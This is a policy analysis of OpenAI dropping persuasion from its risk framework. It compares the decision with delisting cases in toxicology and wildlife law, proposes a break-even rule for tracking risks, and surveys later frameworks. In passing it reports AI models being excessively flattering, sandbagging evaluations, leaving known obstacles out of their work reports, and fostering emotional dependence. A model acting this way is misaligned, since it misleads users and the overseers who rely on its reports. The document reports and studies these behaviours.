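Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of AI persuasion in the US more carefully in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Including the cost of getting people's attention, AI persuasion cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they found that the ordinary methods were much easier to scale up. By this estimate, AI would be useful to campaigns but would hardly be a weapon for controlling nation-states.

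The sceptical argument is convincing for an outsider who must find an audience. It is weaker in three other situations:

- Fading doesn't matter if the action comes at once. Someone who votes, signs or sends money the same day has done it, whatever they think in six months.
- A fraudster needs very few successes. A method that fails with 99 people out of 100 can still be profitable when each attempt costs almost nothing.
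- The companies that run popular chatbots already have the audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to these systems every week, some of them about politics. A developer, or a government with power over one, could slant the answers without having to attract anybody's attention.

Hackenburg and colleagues also worry about the last possibility, pointing out that when both sides in a political contest rely on AI, the supplier can influence the outcome by deciding what its models will argue for. OpenAI's old tests did not cover this, because they measured what a user could do with a model. An outside check for slant in the models themselves would have been a different kind of test.

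The use of AI for persuasion has also changed since 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigners and covert propagandists now use AI to chat with voters by text, and AI also writes a growing share of social media posts. Two-way chat is the format that worked in the experiments, but these reports do not establish that it works for campaigners and propagandists. A published measurement of its effect on an actual vote would be more useful than another paid study.

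### Long relationships with chatbots

OpenAI's persuasion category covered attempts to convince people of something, and the company tested models one conversation at a time. Some harms from chatbots develop over many conversations without anyone trying to persuade the user. A person who confides in a chatbot every day may come to depend on it, or grow more certain of a delusion because the chatbot agrees with it.

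In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI reported that some testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It called these cases apparently benign and said it intended to study emotional reliance further. But it discussed emotional reliance under societal impacts, separately from the persuasion score, so a model that fostered dependence could still have scored Low on persuasion.

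On 25 April 2025, less than two weeks after the removal, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. It withdrew the update a few days later. None of the four tests in the o1 report would obviously have caught the problem, since they measured skills such as winning an argument or tricking someone out of $100. The original category was therefore too broad, because it included honest argument, and also too narrow, because it didn't clearly cover flattery. Keeping it unchanged would have done little to protect people in long relationships with chatbots.

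Such relationships also matter for ordinary persuasion. All the experiments described above tested persuasion by strangers, and people are often more open to someone they know and trust. Researchers don't yet know whether a trusted chatbot could sustain or increase an effect that fades after a single conversation, and this may be the most important gap in the evidence.

### The evidence available in April 2025

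OpenAI had reasonable grounds to think that the persuasion it had measured was far below its bar for severe harm, which was mass casualties or vast economic damage. Its models wrote about as well as ordinary people. Its one published study of lasting effects found almost none after a week, and the propaganda campaigns it had caught reached few people. The best outside evidence pointed to larger and longer-lasting effects, but the conspiracy study had used persuasion to make people's beliefs more accurate. No experiment supported treating persuasion as a risk on the level of biological weapons.

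That does not show that the risk was small. OpenAI's later tests could not have revealed a large effect on opinion, because they did not measure opinion. Later evidence also suggests that the models of the time were more persuasive than a Medium rating implies. The AI persuaders that later beat the experts included ChatGPT-4o, a version of the model that OpenAI had placed on the border between Low and Medium. The comparison is loose, because the researchers pooled several newer models with ChatGPT-4o and OpenAI kept updating it.

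The UK institute's study would have corrected much of this, and it was already in progress when OpenAI made its decision. Its first results appeared three months later. OpenAI could have waited for them with little downside, since persuasion was not delaying any release.

### The evidence available in December 2026

The case for a low rating based on ability no longer holds. OpenAI kept o1 at Medium because it did not outperform top human writers, but a study has now found that AI models outperformed champion debaters who had weeks to prepare. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have struggled to justify rating those models below High if it judged them by skill in a text conversation. It could still have argued for Medium because a "country-wide change agent", the framework's comparison for High, also needs an audience.

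The UK institute appears to take AI's ability to persuade seriously. Its policy forbids sharing the transcripts with outsiders, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone train a more persuasive model.

The evidence that AI persuasion could cause severe harm, though, has changed less than the headlines about superhuman persuasion suggest. The effects are real but shrink to a couple of points within a year, and nobody in the contest with professional fundraisers could give away more than a £1 bonus. No study shows how such effects could lead to mass casualties. Fraud looks like the most plausible route to economic damage on the scale OpenAI counts as severe, given how well AI did in the finance studies, but the stakes in the experiments were an imaginary investment and a small bonus, far less than someone's savings.

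Experiments can't settle the worst case, because researchers aren't allowed to try to talk people into poisoning themselves or sabotaging a power station. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low for ethical reasons. One result was an average shift of 13 points in opinion on policy questions, after which about half of those who started out opposed still did not support the position. Such results suggest that present models are far below the old Critical level, at which they could persuade almost anyone. They provide little evidence about what a more capable model could do after months of winning someone's trust.

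## When low measured risk justifies dropping a category

OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk list after rating its recent models Medium, and later experiments found more persuasive power than its tests had suggested. A low score can have several causes, most of which are poor reasons to remove a risk from a list. Public bodies that list cancer-causing substances and endangered animals have removed entries based on evidence for decades, so their procedures are a useful guide.

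### Four causes of a low score

| Cause | How to recognize it | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is absent or negligible | Sensitive tests find nothing, and someone can explain why the harm would not occur | Removal |
| The test is insensitive | It also misses the danger in cases where testers know it exists | A better test |
| Safeguards are holding the risk down | The score rises when testers switch the safeguards off | Keeping the category, or moving it to a body that will maintain the safeguards |
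| Models are not yet capable enough | The score is low even without safeguards, but rises with each new model | Lighter duties and an early review |

Low measured risk justifies removing a category only when the hazard itself is absent. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough" to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It kept both categories because it expected its systems to become dangerous soon. OpenAI therefore did not treat its models' present weakness as a reason to stop tracking a risk.

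OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, so refusals alone can't explain a low score. It also gives the model the best tools available. It still treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, OpenAI plans to find a way around the problem or assume a cautiously high score.

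### A rule for keeping a category

Suppose an organization wants to track a risk only if tracking prevents more harm than it costs. It should then keep the category while

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance of the harm in a given year, *L* is the loss if it happens, *r* is the share of the risk that tracking removes, and *c* is the yearly cost of tracking. The left side is the loss that tracking prevents in an average year.

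In an example with invented figures, a developer believes that a category could cause a $10 billion loss and that tracking it would halve the risk and cost $5 million a year. Tracking breaks even when *p*, the yearly chance of the loss, is $5 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.1%. For a $200 billion loss, which is closer to what OpenAI counts as severe, the break-even chance would be 0.005%.

A developer needs about 3,000 trials without harm to be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%, the break-even level above which the risk is worth tracking. This assumes that each trial reproduces one year's exposure to the risk and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 1%, ten times the break-even level. If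 *p* were exactly 0.1%, 300 trials would show no harm 74% of the time.

Real tests are less informative than this because none of them reproduces a year of exposure. Testers measure something earlier in the chain of events, such as whether a model can write a convincing scam. Someone then has to estimate how often that ability would lead to the harm, and repeating the test doesn't improve this estimate.

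Uncertainty can also be a reason to keep a category. If the developer is 90% sure that the risk is zero but sees a 10% chance that *p* is 1%, its average estimate is 0.1%, so tracking already breaks even.

A risk can also grow after the decision. If *p* is 0.02% today and doubles every year, it will pass the break-even level in about 2.3 years. The developer could reasonably stop full tracking now, but it should reassess the risk within two years. If *p* doubled every six months, it would reach that level in only 14 months.

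The formula helps locate disagreements. OpenAI's argument that persuasion does not cause severe harm is about *L*. Its argument that society must solve much of the problem is about *r*, because it implies that a developer's own tests and safeguards can remove only a small share of the risk. A low *r* is a good reason to give the work to someone who can do more, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

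The rule covers only harms that someone has put a price on, so it can miss a manipulated election, just as OpenAI's severity criterion can. Developers also rarely say how much risk they would accept, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a category's risk fell below the company's tolerance or the company raised its tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because they relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

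### Saccharin

In 1977 a Canadian study of rats led the US Food and Drug Administration to start restricting the artificial sweetener saccharin. Congress kept saccharin on sale but required a cancer warning on the label. In 1981 the National Toxicology Program, which prepares the US government's Report on Carcinogens, listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen", mainly because it had caused bladder tumors in male rats.

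The government changed its criteria for the report in 1996, according to *Panel Recommends that Saccharin Remain on U.S. List of Carcinogens* (National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, 1997). Reviewers could now consider how a substance causes cancer as well as whether it causes cancer in rodents, and outsiders could petition for a removal. The Calorie Control Council, an industry group, petitioned to remove saccharin that year.

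The saccharin case depended on rat biology. At high doses, sodium saccharin forms solid particles in a rat's urine. The particles damage the bladder lining, the cells multiply to repair it, and tumors can follow. Human urine has a different composition, so scientists did not expect the same process in people.

Two groups of government scientists voted for removal, by 7–3 and 6–2. An outside panel then met in public in October 1997 and voted 4–3 to keep saccharin on the list. The National Toxicology Program's *Summary Minutes* (1997) record the panel's doubts, many of which concerned the sensitivity of the evidence:

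- Bladder cancer takes 30 years or more to develop on average, so the human studies might have ended too soon.
- The largest human study had found extra cases in some subgroups, including nonsmoking women, which an overall average could hide.
- The rats' doses were about 100 times average human consumption, but the gap shrank to between 10 and 13 times after allowing for children, heavy consumers and a different way of comparing doses between species.
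- One reviewer, Kim Hooper, was not convinced that anyone had established the mechanism even in rats.

Samuel Cohen of the University of Nebraska described a study in which researchers found extra cell growth in the bladders of smokers but none in nonsmokers who had consumed a lot of artificial sweetener. The result in smokers showed that the method could detect such changes. AI testers could check a test's sensitivity in the same way, by first trying it on a system they already know to be dangerous.

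Because the reviews had split, the program asked for more evidence and another round of comments. It removed saccharin in 2000, concluding that the rat tumors arose in a way not relevant to humans and that human studies showed no clear link. It conceded that it was "impossible to absolutely conclude" that saccharin posed no threat.

*Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, called the decision a serious mistake. Michael Jacobson, the group's director, argued that no human study had improved on one from 1980 that linked bladder cancer to saccharin and other sweeteners. He also cited tumors in other organs of laboratory animals, which the explanation about rat urine does not cover. But he did not dispute the main new evidence, which was that explanation for the bladder tumors.

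Congress and President Clinton ended the warning labels later in 2000, according to KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010). California removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens in April 2001. *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001* (2001), a notice from OEHHA, the state's health hazard office, explains that saccharin had been listed only because two scientific bodies had identified it as a carcinogen, and both had since changed their minds. The sweetener industry petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2003, and EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste* (2010) removed saccharin from the agency's lists of hazardous substances after the agency examined other toxic effects and the amount of waste.

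Removing a category from an influential list requires particular care, because other bodies may copy the removal without repeating the review. Companies and state legislators, for example, borrow from NIST's AI RMF.

The saccharin case also shows that a commercial motive and good evidence can coexist. An industry group asked for the removal, but it had to persuade reviewers it did not control, and one panel rejected the request. The government had published its criteria four years before the decision and applied them to many other substances. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its five criteria and the removal of persuasion in the same document, so nobody outside the company could object to the criteria before OpenAI used them.

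### Coffee

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how large the risk is at ordinary doses. In 1991, IARC put coffee in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans", because of limited evidence linking it to bladder cancer.

An advisory group later recommended reviewing coffee again, mainly because researchers had published many new studies. IARC (2016) brought together 23 scientists, who reviewed more than 1,000 studies in humans and animals and moved coffee to Group 3, "not classifiable". According to IARC's *Q&A on Monographs Volume 116* (2018), many early studies had not properly allowed for smoking, which causes bladder cancer and is common among coffee drinkers. Most of the better studies since then had found no consistent link between coffee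 and bladder cancer.

IARC's Group 3 classification does not mean that anyone has proved a substance safe. The scientists found that coffee was unlikely to cause cancers of the breast, prostate and pancreas, but they could reach no conclusion for more than 20 other cancers. A single risk score hides the difference between finding no effect and being unable to tell.

IARC also looked for the part of the old concern that was still justified. In 1991 it had listed hot maté, a South American herbal drink, as a probable cause of cancer of the esophagus. An analysis of 1,400 cases showed that the risk rose with the temperature of the maté, regardless of how much people drank. IARC had named the wrong cause, so it replaced the hot maté category with one for all drinks above 65 °C, which it listed as probably carcinogenic, and moved cooler maté to Group 3.

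OpenAI could have treated persuasion similarly, by replacing it with a narrower entry for manipulation.

### Endangered species

The US Endangered Species Act is a useful precedent because Congress planned for the possibility that a removal would be wrong. In February 2026 the government removed the wood stork, a wading bird of the southeastern United States, from its list of threatened species. The bird had gone onto the list in 1984 after its numbers fell by more than 75% in about 50 years.

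The law requires officials to judge a removal by the same five factors as a listing: loss of habitat, overuse, disease or predation, inadequate regulation, and other threats. They must rely solely on the best scientific and commercial data available. *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2026) describes how the service prepared a scientific assessment and sent it to six independent reviewers, only two of whom replied. The service published a proposal in 2023 and answered public comments before deciding.

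Critics objected that the stork had not met every target in its recovery plan. The plan called for an average of 1.5 chicks per nest each year in southern Florida, but recent averages were between 0.8 and 1.1. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service replied that the plan was not binding, that the population there was stable or growing, and that bald eagles and brown pelicans had recovered with fewer than one chick per nest. This is a reasonable biological argument, but an agency invites suspicion when it sets a target and then decides the target need not be met. AI developers have the same problem when they revise a threshold that a model is approaching.

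When officials remove a recovered species from the list of protected species, the US Endangered Species Act requires them to monitor it for at least five years, because its numbers may have depended on the protections it lost. They don't have to monitor a species removed for another reason, such as an error in the original listing. For example, they removed the Idaho springsnail in 2007 without monitoring after scientists found that it belonged to a more widespread species.

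The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service (2008) give detailed instructions for monitoring a species after its removal in *Post-Delisting Monitoring Plan Guidance Under the Endangered Species Act*. Officials should publish a complete draft of the monitoring plan with the proposed removal, use methods comparable to those used before delisting so that the data will show any decline, and decide in advance which results would trigger action. They should not spend monitoring money on managing the species, because the purpose is to learn whether it is secure without legal protection. The government still uses this approach, and the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Post-Delisting Monitoring Plan Guidance* (2018) shows a renewal in April 2026.

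The guidance also covers a problem similar to relocation. The piping plover, a small shorebird, depends on landowners who fence off its nests. In a hypothetical example, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service write that one of the most important jobs after removal would be to check whether landowners and other partners keep their promises to protect the bird. A developer that moves a risk to another team could likewise check a year later whether that team is doing the work.

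The government plans to monitor the wood stork for ten years and can quickly put it back on the list in an emergency. Other laws, including one that protects migratory birds, still apply.

| | Saccharin | Coffee | Wood stork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prompted the review | An industry group | A scientific advisory group | The government, which must review listed species every five years |
| Decisive evidence | The rat tumors arose in a way not expected in humans | Better studies that allowed for smoking | A larger population and a wider breeding range |
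| Outside checks | A public panel and public comments | 23 scientists from several countries | Independent reviewers and public comments |
| What remained | A statement that nobody could prove saccharin completely safe | An entry in Group 3, and a new listing for very hot drinks | Other wildlife laws and ten years of monitoring |

These cases are easier than AI in that coffee stays the same from year to year and bird populations usually decline slowly enough for someone to notice. A new AI model can have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and Stelling and colleagues warn that some AI harms could be irreversible, leaving little chance to learn from mistakes. Removing a category and watching what happens is therefore more defensible for a harm that builds slowly than for one like a pandemic, which might itself be the first sign that removing the category was a mistake.

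### Short lists and dormant entries

A short list helps senior staff focus, because they can follow only so many risks and a minor entry takes time they could have spent on a major one. It also reduces testing work, which grows with the number of releases. At OpenAI, each tracked category needs automated tests and occasional, slower expert studies to check those tests.

False alarms become more common as a list grows. If each category's test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time and the errors are independent, 14% of harmless models would set off at least one false alarm with three categories, and 40% would with ten. Each alarm can delay a useful product, and staff who see many may stop taking them seriously. A false alarm about saccharin, a sweetener widely used by people with diabetes, kept a cancer warning on the product for more than 20 years.

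These are good arguments against testing every model for every conceivable risk, but weaker arguments against listing a risk at all. An organization can keep a risk on its list as a *dormant entry*, which doesn't require testing each release but records who is responsible for the risk, when it will next be reviewed, and which events would bring the review forward.

Suppose that in the invented example a dormant entry costs $100,000 a year and removes 5% of the risk, because the reviewer sometimes notices trouble in time. The entry breaks even when *p* is 0.02%, the level at which the growing risk in the example started. Full tracking is better only when *p* exceeds about 0.11%. Between those levels, a dormant entry is better than either removing the category or tracking it fully.

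OpenAI's Research Categories resemble dormant entries, and some include a planned response. For example, if a model proved useful for making nuclear weapons, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. But OpenAI promises only to review these categories "periodically". IARC took 25 years to re-evaluate coffee, so an entry without a review date can stay dormant for a long time.

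The main danger of dormant entries is that a company can use them to look diligent while doing nothing. Setting a fixed date for review and publishing the result would make that harder. Removing the entry would hardly help, because developers make almost no commitments to look for risks outside their lists, and there is no obvious way for a removed risk to be added again.

### Risks that are hard to measure

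One objection to OpenAI's measurability criterion is that it drops risks for being hard to test, regardless of how dangerous they are. It also rewards companies for neglecting a risk, since a company that never pays for a good test can keep saying that none exists.

The requirement has a sensible basis, because a poor test removes little of the risk, so *r* is small and the money may be wasted. A poor test can also do harm by giving people false confidence. For example, OpenAI's persuasion scores came partly from games between chatbots, and a reader could easily have mistaken a Medium rating for a finding about real people.

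But *r* measures how well the current method works, and a bad method does not lower *p* or *L*. Poor measurement is therefore a reason to stop relying on a test until there is a better one. In the meantime, a developer can use other evidence, such as expert judgment, outside studies and reports of misuse, and lean toward caution when these sources conflict.

Caution about removing a category also needs a limit. On the saccharin panel, Hooper was reluctant to dismiss the rat tumors until scientists knew how bladder cancer arises in humans, according to the National Toxicology Program. That standard might have kept saccharin on the list indefinitely, mainly because of gaps in knowledge about bladder cancer. A more workable standard is to ask what evidence would show that the risk was below the break-even level, and whether anyone could collect it within a few years. If nobody could, keeping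 the category as a dormant entry is more honest than giving it a meaningless score or removing it.

### A test for removal

A body that wants to remove a category because the risk is low should be able to show five things:

1. *New evidence.* It has learned something since it listed the risk, and it can say how this answers the original reason for listing. A change of criteria does not count as evidence about the risk.
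2. *Sensitive measurement.* Its tests would probably have detected a risk large enough to matter, with safeguards switched off and in the groups of people most likely to suffer harm.
3. *A named new home.* A particular team or institution has accepted whatever remains of the risk, along with the money and authority to deal with it.
4. *Continued monitoring.* Someone will keep collecting comparable data and publish it on fixed dates, at intervals short enough for the speed at which models are improving.
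5. *A condition for return.* The body has said in advance which result or incident would put the category back on the list.

If the evidence and measurement are good but the other arrangements are missing, the body should wait to drop the category until it has made them. If the evidence or measurement is poor, the body should at most downgrade the category. A category listed by mistake, as the Idaho springsnail was, needs much less monitoring than one whose risk fell because safeguards worked.

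OpenAI's removal of persuasion did badly on this test. OpenAI named policies that would cover the risk and promised to keep investigating misuse and studying how persuasive its models were, but it named no team to take over the risk. It published no new evidence that the risk was small, and its existing evaluations were insensitive. It set no schedule for reporting on persuasion and did not say what result would bring the category back, promising only in general terms to update its categories when it learned something significant. OpenAI therefore had a case for downgrading persuasion, but not for removing it.

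Some removals don't depend on the size of the risk. The Trump administration told NIST to delete references to misinformation in the name of free speech, so measuring the risk is not enough to judge that decision. But people still exposed to the risk need to know who will deal with it and what would make the government reconsider.

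## Where manipulation risk went after OpenAI removed it

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it said it would handle the risk elsewhere. It kept working to counter the misuse of its models for propaganda and fraud, and it now tests for emotional dependence on chatbots, which the old category hardly covered. But it stopped publishing measurements of how well its models can change people's minds, and it has not said what result on manipulation would lead it to hold back a release.

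### The three homes OpenAI named

The Model Spec allows a model to write general political persuasion, such as the case for a policy, but not material tailored to exploit a particular person or group. It also forbids the model to flatter users or pursue an agenda of its own. These rules concern what a model is willing to do, so a user who tricks the model into ignoring them can use whatever persuasive ability it has. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, according to *Safety*, its index of safety posts.

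OpenAI's usage policies apply to customers. Since October 2025 they have banned scams, political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. OpenAI can close the account of someone who breaks them, but only after that person has had access to the model.

OpenAI also investigates misuse after release, shutting down the accounts responsible and publishing some of what it finds. It was still doing this in October 2026, when it reported disrupting what it called AI-enabled "false front" operations. But influence operations seem to be absent from its newest account of how it controls its most capable models, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). According to a Japanese news summary of that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), investigators look for four things after release: cyberattacks, biological misuse, attempts to copy a model's abilities,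 and misbehavior by the model itself.

| Home | What it covers | Tests before release | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked Category, until April 2025 | How persuasive the model is | Yes | Yes, at High |
| Model Spec | How the model should behave | Some, of whether it follows the rules | Possibly, but at no published score |
| Usage policies | What customers may do | No | No |
| Investigations | Misuse that OpenAI detects | No | No |

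The "possibly" comes from two later promises. In May 2025, after withdrawing the update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even with only qualitative evidence. The November 2026 document also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it goes to the public, 日本時事新聞 reports. Reviewers could presumably stop a manipulative model at either point, but OpenAI has not said what they would have to find to do so. With a Tracked Category, outsiders at least know that OpenAI ought to act when a model reaches High.

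### What later system cards test

Persuasion scores disappeared from OpenAI's system cards immediately. The card for o3 and o4-mini came out on 16 April 2025, the day after the revision, and covered only the three new Tracked Categories. OpenAI had promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its Preparedness findings with each frontier release. It has done so, but the findings no longer include persuasion. Nineteen months later, the tracked capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are still biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

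OpenAI does run some related tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on deceiving users, with one test built around coding and another around a broken search tool. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. These tests measure whether a model is honest with its user, so a model could pass them all and still be very good at producing propaganda for a user who asked for it.

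Another test covers prompts that try to trick a model into producing abuse, disinformation or hate. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that an updated version of GPT-5 avoided unsafe answers to such prompts 98.1% of the time, up from 96.7%. The figure combines all three subjects, so it shows little about disinformation in particular. It also does not measure how convincing the model's disinformation would be if it complied, only whether it resists the request.

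### Emotional reliance

The same addendum introduced OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. Another AI model grades the answers, and the score is the share that do not break OpenAI's policies. The 15 August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7%, and its 3 October replacement scored 97.6%. On a companion test with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the score rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts on the update.

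OpenAI built both tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores do not measure how often ordinary conversations went wrong. But in a blog post published the same day, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also said it would include both tests in its routine safety testing of future models.

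OpenAI released the August version before these tests existed and scored it only afterward. A test before release would have exposed the weakness before so many people used the model. But OpenAI fixed most of the problems the test measures within seven weeks, which supports its view that it can correct some problems after release.

By September 2026, emotional reliance was also one of six areas in OpenAI's tests for users under 18. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in all six. OpenAI says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, or present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships.

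The best evidence that OpenAI moved manipulation risk elsewhere is that it now tests before release for user dependence, a harm its old persuasion scores could miss. These tests measure the model's replies, so they cannot establish whether a real person becomes dependent over several months. OpenAI runs its routine safety tests without safeguards outside the model, to check that the model itself meets the company's "safety bar", but it does not publish a passing score.

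### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. Flynn and colleagues write that it applies to a model that someone could misuse to change what people believe and do, "systematically and substantially", in certain high-stakes situations while they interact with it. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result.

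This definition is much narrower than OpenAI's old category. A model would not qualify by writing a good op-ed or by changing many people's minds about something trivial. But the definition suits long-term chatbot use better than OpenAI's single-conversation tests did. A model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case before external launch, so a result on manipulation can delay a release.

Google has tested models against the manipulation threshold, and said in its November 2025 safety report that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. That result didn't require Google to give anything up, so it doesn't show what the company would do if an important product reached the threshold.

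In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower warning levels only in "certain domains", and it did not say in its announcement whether manipulation is one of them. The original threshold stayed in place.

Google DeepMind's example weakens the idea that OpenAI had to remove the category. Both companies sell general-purpose chatbots and face the same difficulties in measuring how those chatbots affect people. Google DeepMind responded by calling its threshold exploratory and paying for experiments with thousands of participants.

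### The EU's four specified risks

The EU Code of Practice asks companies to look for any systemic risk their models might create. It also names four that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behavior or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The targets may be large populations or individuals who make high-stakes decisions. The drafters were particularly concerned about long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

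For each of the four risks, a signatory must work out how the harm could happen, evaluate the model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but only for systemic risks other than these four.

The four risks come from a longer list. The first draft of the European guidance, in November 2024, had six entries, including persuasion and manipulation, automated AI research, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had kept the persuasion entry but narrowed it to harmful manipulation, and had downgraded discrimination to a list of risks that companies might consider.

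The third draft of the code came out a month before OpenAI revised its framework, so OpenAI could already see that European regulators were likely to ask about manipulation when it decided to stop tracking persuasion. It still signed the code that summer, as did Google and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the four risks, and Meta refused to sign.

### What returned in May 2026

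OpenAI re-listed manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of the safety framework the EU code requires. When it announced the document, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to its legal duties. For biology, the new document's middle tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word. OpenAI could not reuse the Preparedness Framework in the same way for manipulation because it had already removed that category.

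Manipulation came back mainly as a definition. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. The wording is close to the EU's but leaves out beliefs, high-stakes decision-makers and undetectable influence. A chatbot that slowly talks a central banker into a bad decision easily fits the EU definition. It could also fit OpenAI's, since the examples are not exhaustive. But those examples are all organized campaigns, the kind of manipulation a company is most likely to catch by monitoring accounts.

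The new framework treats its four risks very differently:

| Risk | Does OpenAI estimate its probability and severity? | Capability tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Three |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Three, mainly about biological and chemical weapons |
| Loss of control | Yes | Three, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet | None |

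OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory because of the subject's "nascency as a systemic risk area". It also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, yet it wrote those down. The second tier, for example, describes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI had also published four levels of persuasion in 2023, which gave it a rough starting point.

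Without tiers, the framework's main rule is hard to apply to manipulation. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. This nominally covers manipulation, but the company judges acceptability by reviewing the tiers for each risk and adding a safety margin. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, a precaution it cannot take for a risk that has no threshold.

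The missing tiers may also mean that OpenAI does not comply with the EU code. The public document is only a summary, and the full version for European regulators could contain more. The summary refers to "this risk tier" for manipulation but does not include one. If the full version has no tier either, OpenAI has not met the code's requirement.

### A lower threshold for severe harm

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

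The lower figures resemble those in California's law, which also counts serious injuries toward the 50. They make it easier for manipulation to qualify as severe harm. If a model helped criminals steal $5 billion from pension savers in one coordinated scheme, the loss would meet the new framework's threshold but fall far below the old one. OpenAI's 2025 argument that persuasion does not cause severe harm therefore depended partly on where the company had set the threshold.

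The words "single incident" could still exclude a lot of harm. Ten thousand unconnected fraudsters might use the same model to steal a total of $5 billion without any one scheme approaching $1 billion. But figures such as the $1 billion are only examples. OpenAI's broader definition covers any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, and its definition of manipulation mentions undermining democratic processes. Damage to an election can therefore count even if it causes no deaths and can't be given a dollar value.

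### Manipulation on current lists

| List | Does it include manipulation? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No | No persuasion test or threshold |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | A definition without tiers, and a preference for monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025, updated April 2026) | Yes | A safety case before external launch if a model reaches the threshold |
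| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0, February 2026) | No separate category | No threshold |
| Meta's framework (February 2025, revised April 2026) | Not among the two domains of 2025 | No threshold in the 2025 version |
| xAI's framework (August 2025, revised June 2026) | No separate category in 2025 | A limit on dishonesty, which xAI dropped in June 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Yes, as one of four specified risks | Scenarios, evaluations and risk tiers |
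| California's frontier AI law (in force January 2026) | No | Developers need not cover it |

Anthropic and xAI have agreed to do more than the table shows. Both signed the part of the EU code that lists manipulation, so they must give European regulators an assessment of that risk even if their own frameworks have no separate entry for it.

California's law focuses on help with weapons, models that escape control, and serious crimes a model commits without human oversight. Those crimes include theft by false pretenses, so the law could cover a model that swindles people on its own initiative, but it does not cover propaganda. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and Europe, but the framework includes manipulation only because of the European rules.

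### Monitoring after release or testing before it

OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, "are best addressed through system level mitigations", including monitoring after release. An influence operation needs accounts, targets, a schedule and a way of reaching an audience, none of which exists when a company tests a model in the lab. Investigators can see some of these once people use the model. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's investigations combine AI agents with human reviewers and that the company values being able to gather evidence across several accounts.

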